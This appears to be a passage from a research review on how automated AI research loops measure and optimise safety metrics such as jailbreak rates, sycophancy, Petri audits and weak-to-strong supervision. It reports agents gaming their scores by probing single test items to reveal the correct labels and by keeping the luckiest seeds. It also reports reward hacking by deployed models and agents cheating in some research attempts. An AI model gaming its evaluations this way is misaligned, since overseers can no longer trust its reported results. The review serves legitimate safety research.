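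These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test sampled full responses and searched them for a keyword. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but in absolute terms it was 17 percentage points, so the riskiest prompts must have produced failures fairly often.

In an experiment that comes close to ranking methods, Jones and colleagues imagined an attacker with a fixed budget who could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. They used the forecasts to predict which choice would find the riskier prompt. The prediction was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%. Ranking two training methods is much harder when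 one only halves the other's failure rate.

### Making failures more common

Researchers can also put a model under pressure until it fails often enough to measure. If an attack raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 30%, detecting a halving of the rate takes about 120 trials per model instead of 47,000. Jailbreak benchmarks and Petri audits gain precision this way.

But the failure rate under attack can fall without an equal fall in ordinary use. Suppose an attack works by role-play, while most of a model's ordinary failures come from misreading ambiguous requests. Training the model to resist role-play could halve its failures under attack and leave the ordinary rate unchanged. Jones and colleagues note that a search for failures can find some that are too rare to come up in practice and miss others because it searches the wrong kind of input.

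In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared deliberately difficult prompts with real usage at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next response. A grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. They studied about 1.3 million conversations and made predictions for three releases in the GPT-5 series.

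They compared these replays with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. The comparison covers at most 27 combinations of category and release, so 54% can't be distinguished from guessing, though the prompts may have some predictive value that a sample this small would miss.

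This is direct evidence that results on difficult prompts can differ from results in ordinary use. It may not fully apply to a loop, because successive releases differ in many ways, while a loop compares variants of one model. Part of the gap may also arise because OpenAI chose prompts on which earlier models had failed, and some of those failures may have been due to chance. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and they appeared to judge replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as they did real ones.

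Replay was less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which replay predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 responses when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and production environments. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted rates better than simply assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories.

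Replay counts failures directly, so it needs very large samples when failures are rare. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the upper bound given by the rule of three after 100,000 conversations without a case of it. Detecting a halving of the real rate of calculator hacking would take about 134,000 replayed responses per model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replay as an addition to targeted tests, which still have to cover the rarest and most severe failures.

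### Ranking methods with rough estimates

Detecting a halving of the failure rate with 80% power requires a standard error of about 18% of the rate for each model. None of the estimators described here has been shown to be that accurate on rare safety failures. If 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth, and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, two failure rates must differ by a factor of about 100 to be reliably told apart. With only 128 responses per estimate, Yang and colleagues' method has a typical 95% error of a factor of 15, which raises the detectable difference to a factor of about 230.

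These calculations may be too pessimistic if an estimator makes similar errors on similar models. An estimator that reports five times the true rate for every method would still rank them correctly. Replay may benefit because variants of one model would all face the same unrealistic tools. It already comes closest to ranking models correctly. Across all categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time, though it did so by counting failures in very large samples. Importance sampling is less likely to benefit, because it builds a separate unsafe version of each model and may miss different failures each time.

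A tenfold error matters much less when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. If the estimated failure rate is 1 in 100 million and the model will write a billion responses a day, the developer can expect between 1 and 100 failures a day. The decision may be the same across that range, because some kinds of failure are tolerable at 100 a day and others are unacceptable even at 1.

Even so, such an estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can look stable even when the unsafe copy has missed a whole class of failures. The rule of three gives a guaranteed bound for the prompts a team samples from, if the judge catches the failures. But showing that a rate is below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million responses without a failure.

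## Which safety metrics automated loops can climb today

Besides rare failures, automated loops also struggle with failures that appear only after hours or days of work, because each observation takes so long. Loops have improved scores on most other kinds of safety metric, though not always with a separate test to confirm the gain.

The table lists metrics roughly from easiest to hardest. The costs for conversations and long tasks are rough estimates, and the arithmetic is below.

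| Kind of metric | Example | Main source of noise | Cost per scored method | Detectable gain | Has a loop climbed it, with a gain confirmed on another test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Picking the better of two responses | Test items, training seed | A training run of under two hours | About 4 points on 1,000 shared items | Yes on new datasets, no at production scale |
| Probability margin | Probability of a safe answer against an unsafe one | Test items, training seed | One training run and no sampling | About 2.5 points on 200 items, if the margin tracks behaviour | Only as part of a mixed set of benchmarks |
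| Judged failure rate | Share of jailbreaks that succeed | Test items, sampled responses | 30 minutes of training, plus up to 30 minutes per benchmark | 9 to 14 points on 200 items | Yes |
| Judged conversation | Petri audit | Scenarios that the auditor invents | 47 to 71 processor-hours on large models | About 0.5 points out of 10 with 548 conversations | Climbed, but without a separate test |
| Rare failure | Harmful reply once in 1,000 responses | Too few failures to count | About 47,000 responses | A halving of the rate | No |
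| Long agentic task | Cheating during days of research | Too few runs | About $400,000 for 200 runs | 9 to 14 points on 200 runs | No |

### Tasks with known answers

An automated loop can improve a metric most easily when a program can check every answer. For example, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model with labels from a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

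The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The teacher labelled which of two chat responses was better, with many mistakes, and the student learned from those labels. The score was

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct. The score measures accuracy, not unsafe behaviour, so it is a safety metric only in a loose sense.

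Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the accuracy gap between the teacher and the best possible student. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Even if the gap were only 10 points, the agents' lead would be about 7 points, which is easy to detect on 1,000 items.

The 97% is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw a score each time. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next one and repeated the process. Agents also changed their answer to a single test item and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. This trick requires a precise score, since with a noisy judge the effect of one changed answer would be lost in the variation between runs. Rounding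 the displayed score, as the Ladder does, would have made the trick much harder. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, agents submit trained models instead of predictions, which prevents it.

The agents had searched only on chat data, so the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code. They could retune a method's settings but not change the method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which are much weaker on code.

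A method that exploits a shortcut in its data can still pass a test from a different source. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. Shortcuts of this kind also worked on the separate set of test problems. Wen and colleagues therefore used only the chat data for the search, and they recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

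The loop's clearest failure came at production scale, when the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the fuller account, it was one that had recovered 78% of the gap. The method uses the capable model's own preferences to correct labels that look wrong, and on production data those preferences were too weak to help. The team tried only one method and one simple way of reading the preferences, so this is weak evidence about how other methods would transfer.

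### Judged failure rates

Loops that target unsafe behaviour directly often optimise a failure rate scored by a model judge. The ten single-failure searches described earlier are the broadest evidence that this works, and two other systems provide further evidence.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that starts from a single example of unsafe behaviour. One agent hypothesises which kinds of request cause the failure and writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each hypothesis. Another agent then trains the model up to 30 times, adjusting the mix of training data and settings such as the learning rate. It aims for a failure rate below 5% and a capability loss of no more than 1%, with as few false refusals as possible. This search is narrower than one in which agents invent training methods.

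The final tests are small. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses produce 1,000 to 1,200 harmful requests. The system uses about 70% of the material for training and 20% for choosing settings, which leaves 10%, or 100 to 120 harmful requests from unfamiliar hypotheses, for the final test. On sycophancy, the trained Qwen2.5-7B model failed on 5.3% of these requests, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. A test this small can show that a model has improved a lot, but not that it has met a 5% target.

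Zhang and colleagues compared the system with simpler ways of choosing training data. For jailbreaks that nest several tricks in one request, they generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst responses, and trained the model on corrected versions. This left a failure rate of 19% on the requests used to choose settings and 12.7% on the final test. Training on an older public dataset meant to reduce sycophancy made the model more sycophantic.

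The stronger evidence comes from benchmarks that other researchers wrote. The table shows the Qwen model's scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% ± 2.3 | 42.0% ± 2.5 |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% ± 2.5 | 70.4% ± 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, after sycophancy training | 52.9% ± 2.5 | 52.4% ± 2.5 |
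| GPQA, a science test, after sycophancy training | 31.5% ± 2.3 | 33.5% ± 2.3 |

The ± figures match one standard error on about 400 items. If that is what they are, both safety gains are more than seven standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The capability results are much less certain. With 400 shared items and 20% disagreement, the minimum detectable difference is about 6 points, so these tests are too imprecise to enforce a limit of 1%.

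The capability gate in the ten single-failure searches has the same weakness. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a retitled version of their study, claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

A3 did much less for Llama-3.1-8B. That model lost general ability so easily that the agent used ordinary examples for 85% of the training data, leaving 15% for the safety problem. The sycophancy rate fell by just over 2 points, which could easily be chance on a test of this size. The settings that worked for Qwen cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%.

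*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer loop that repeats the whole process in rounds. In each round, three automated attack methods look for requests that draw unsafe responses from the current model. The loop tries combinations of attack data and training methods, including A3's, in small pilots, then runs full training on the most promising ones. A candidate replaces the current model only if it is safer and stays within limits on how much instruction following it loses and how often it refuses harmless requests. The loop sets these limits relative to the original model, so small losses in each round can't add up to a large one.

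Zheng and colleagues tested the results with X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that the loop had not trained against. Its average success rate across four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The reported percentages fit a test of 159 requests per model, which would make the drop about 12 standard errors even if all four models tended to fail on the same requests. The claim that all four models beat every frontier model in the comparison has weaker support. The closest pair is 43.40% against 56.69%, and on tests of that size the gap is a little over two standard errors.

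### Judged conversations

In the single-failure searches, a method could fix the targeted problem and make another worse without lowering its score. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two searches, each a week long, that scored ten failures together on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The ten included deception, misinformation, sycophancy, child safety problems and harmful uplift (help with dangerous activities). In these searches, the agents optimized the Petri audit score directly.

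One audit uses fewer resources than a full set of benchmarks because the same conversations provide ratings for all ten failures. With three to five benchmarks per failure, every submission would need 30 to 50 separate evaluations of about 200 items each, or 6,000 to 10,000 responses, while an audit has 548 conversations. However, the audit relies on a single judge, whose errors can affect the whole score, whereas a faulty scorer in a set of benchmarks from different sources distorts only its own part.

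Each submission still took a lot of computing. Each search gave 12 agents eight H100 graphics processors apiece for seven days, or about 16,000 processor-hours in total. That averages 47 processor-hours per submission on the smaller model and 71 on the larger one, including training and any idle time.

| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions that passed every gate | 267 | 137 |
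| Average audit rating, untrained model (1 is safest) | 6.20 | 6.54 |
| Best average audit rating | 4.92 | 4.30 |
| Headroom closed after one day | 17.1% | 20.2% |
| Headroom closed after three days | 18.3% | 38.7% |
| Headroom closed after seven days | 21.6% | 38.7% |

Overall, the averages fell by 1.3 and 2.2 points, which is large compared with the noise. If ratings vary about as much as in the earlier deception audits, the difference between two 548-conversation averages has a standard error of about 0.2 points. But the smaller model's progress after the third day was only about 0.2 points, so luck could explain it. Chen and colleagues plotted scores from a final repeat audit, which removes some of the luck, though choosing the highest of several hundred repeat scores would reintroduce some.

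The agents were optimising for the audit, so it can't also serve as an independent check. Chen and colleagues report no other safety test of these winners, so the joint runs are weaker evidence of general improvement than the single-failure searches.

To avoid the zeros that a plain geometric mean can produce, the two runs used a new scoring rule:

headroom closed = (number of failures improved / 10) × geometric mean of the headroom closed on those failures.

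However, this rule barely penalises a method for neglecting its weakest area. The winning method on the smaller model closed 53.7% of the headroom on sexual content but only 9.4% on harmful uplift. If it had made harmful uplift slightly worse instead, the geometric mean would have excluded that failure, and the score would have fallen only from 21.6% to 21.4%. When one failure improves less than about a third as much as the others, letting it get slightly worse raises the score.

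A separate gate rejects significant regressions, but it did so only twice in the two searches. Harmful uplift got worse in 135 of the 340 submissions on the smaller model, more often than any other failure did. The scoring rule may have contributed, although harmful uplift could be harder to reduce than the other failures.

The larger model's winner passed the gate on refusals of harmless requests by only 0.001. The judge rates every conversation from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10, and a submission fails if the lower end of its 95% interval is above the upper end of the untrained model's, which was 1.005. The winner averaged 1.015, with an interval from 1.004 to 1.030. Rating a single conversation one point higher would have raised the average by 0.0018, so another audit of the same model could easily have rejected it.

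The winner's average was only 0.013 above the untrained model's. The best submission that failed only this gate scored 42.8%, so a slightly looser limit wouldn't have changed the headline result much. The GLM-4-32B winner was just as close, with the lower end of its interval exactly at the limit of 1.024.

Chen and colleagues also tried having a current model align a more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues describe a research programme built from such steps, in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. The programme requires that the first generation isn't scheming, and they hope that small steps in capability will keep the extra research within the agents' abilities. The step that Chen and colleagues tested was very small. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it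 worked on scores 158.

The agent could create training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the headroom on the ten-failure audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%. The best solution used about 2,400 examples, compared with roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, an openly published model.

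This is an impressive result for so little data, but the two percentages aren't fully comparable. The 65% is the highest of more than 50 noisy scores on the measure the agent was optimising, so it is probably a little too high. The early version had also received some training on alignment-relevant data before the agent started. Anthropic's full training has to address far more than these ten failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the agent's gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

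### Failures that take days to appear

None of these loops has climbed a safety metric based on days of work. In the single-failure searches, short training runs and tests let the agents try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues think that when the remaining failures take many long runs to measure, alignment progress may become slower than capability progress, where feedback is easier to get, but they don't expect it to stop.

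In the weak-to-strong study, each of nine agents worked for about 89 hours at $22 an hour, so one agent's share of the project cost about $2,000. If a loop tried to reduce cheating in research projects of this length, scoring one method on 200 projects would cost about $400,000 and would detect a change of 9 to 14 points. Scoring 150 methods would cost about $60 million. The language model alone, at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report, would cost about $70,000 per method.

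Both money and time limit the loop. Even if all 200 projects ran at once, each score would take nearly four days, so a loop that waited for every result before choosing its next change could make only about 100 changes in a year.

Shorter tasks are difficult too when the failure is rare. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues cheated in only 2.4% of their research attempts, which probably took an hour or two each. To detect a halving of that rate, a loop would need about 2,000 attempts for each version of the agent, more than the entire study produced.

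Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast whether a method will work, so that a loop does long runs only for the most promising ideas. They also propose finding short tests that predict the results of long ones and developing better rules for stopping an experiment early.

Researchers could check whether a short test ranks models in the same order as the long task, as suggested earlier for probability margins. With 20 long runs for each of 30 models, this would cost about $1.2 million at the price above. Twenty runs per model would reliably separate only models whose failure rates differ by roughly 30 to 45 percentage points, so the check would work best on models chosen to be very different. It would leave open whether the short test can rank the similar models that a loop produces.
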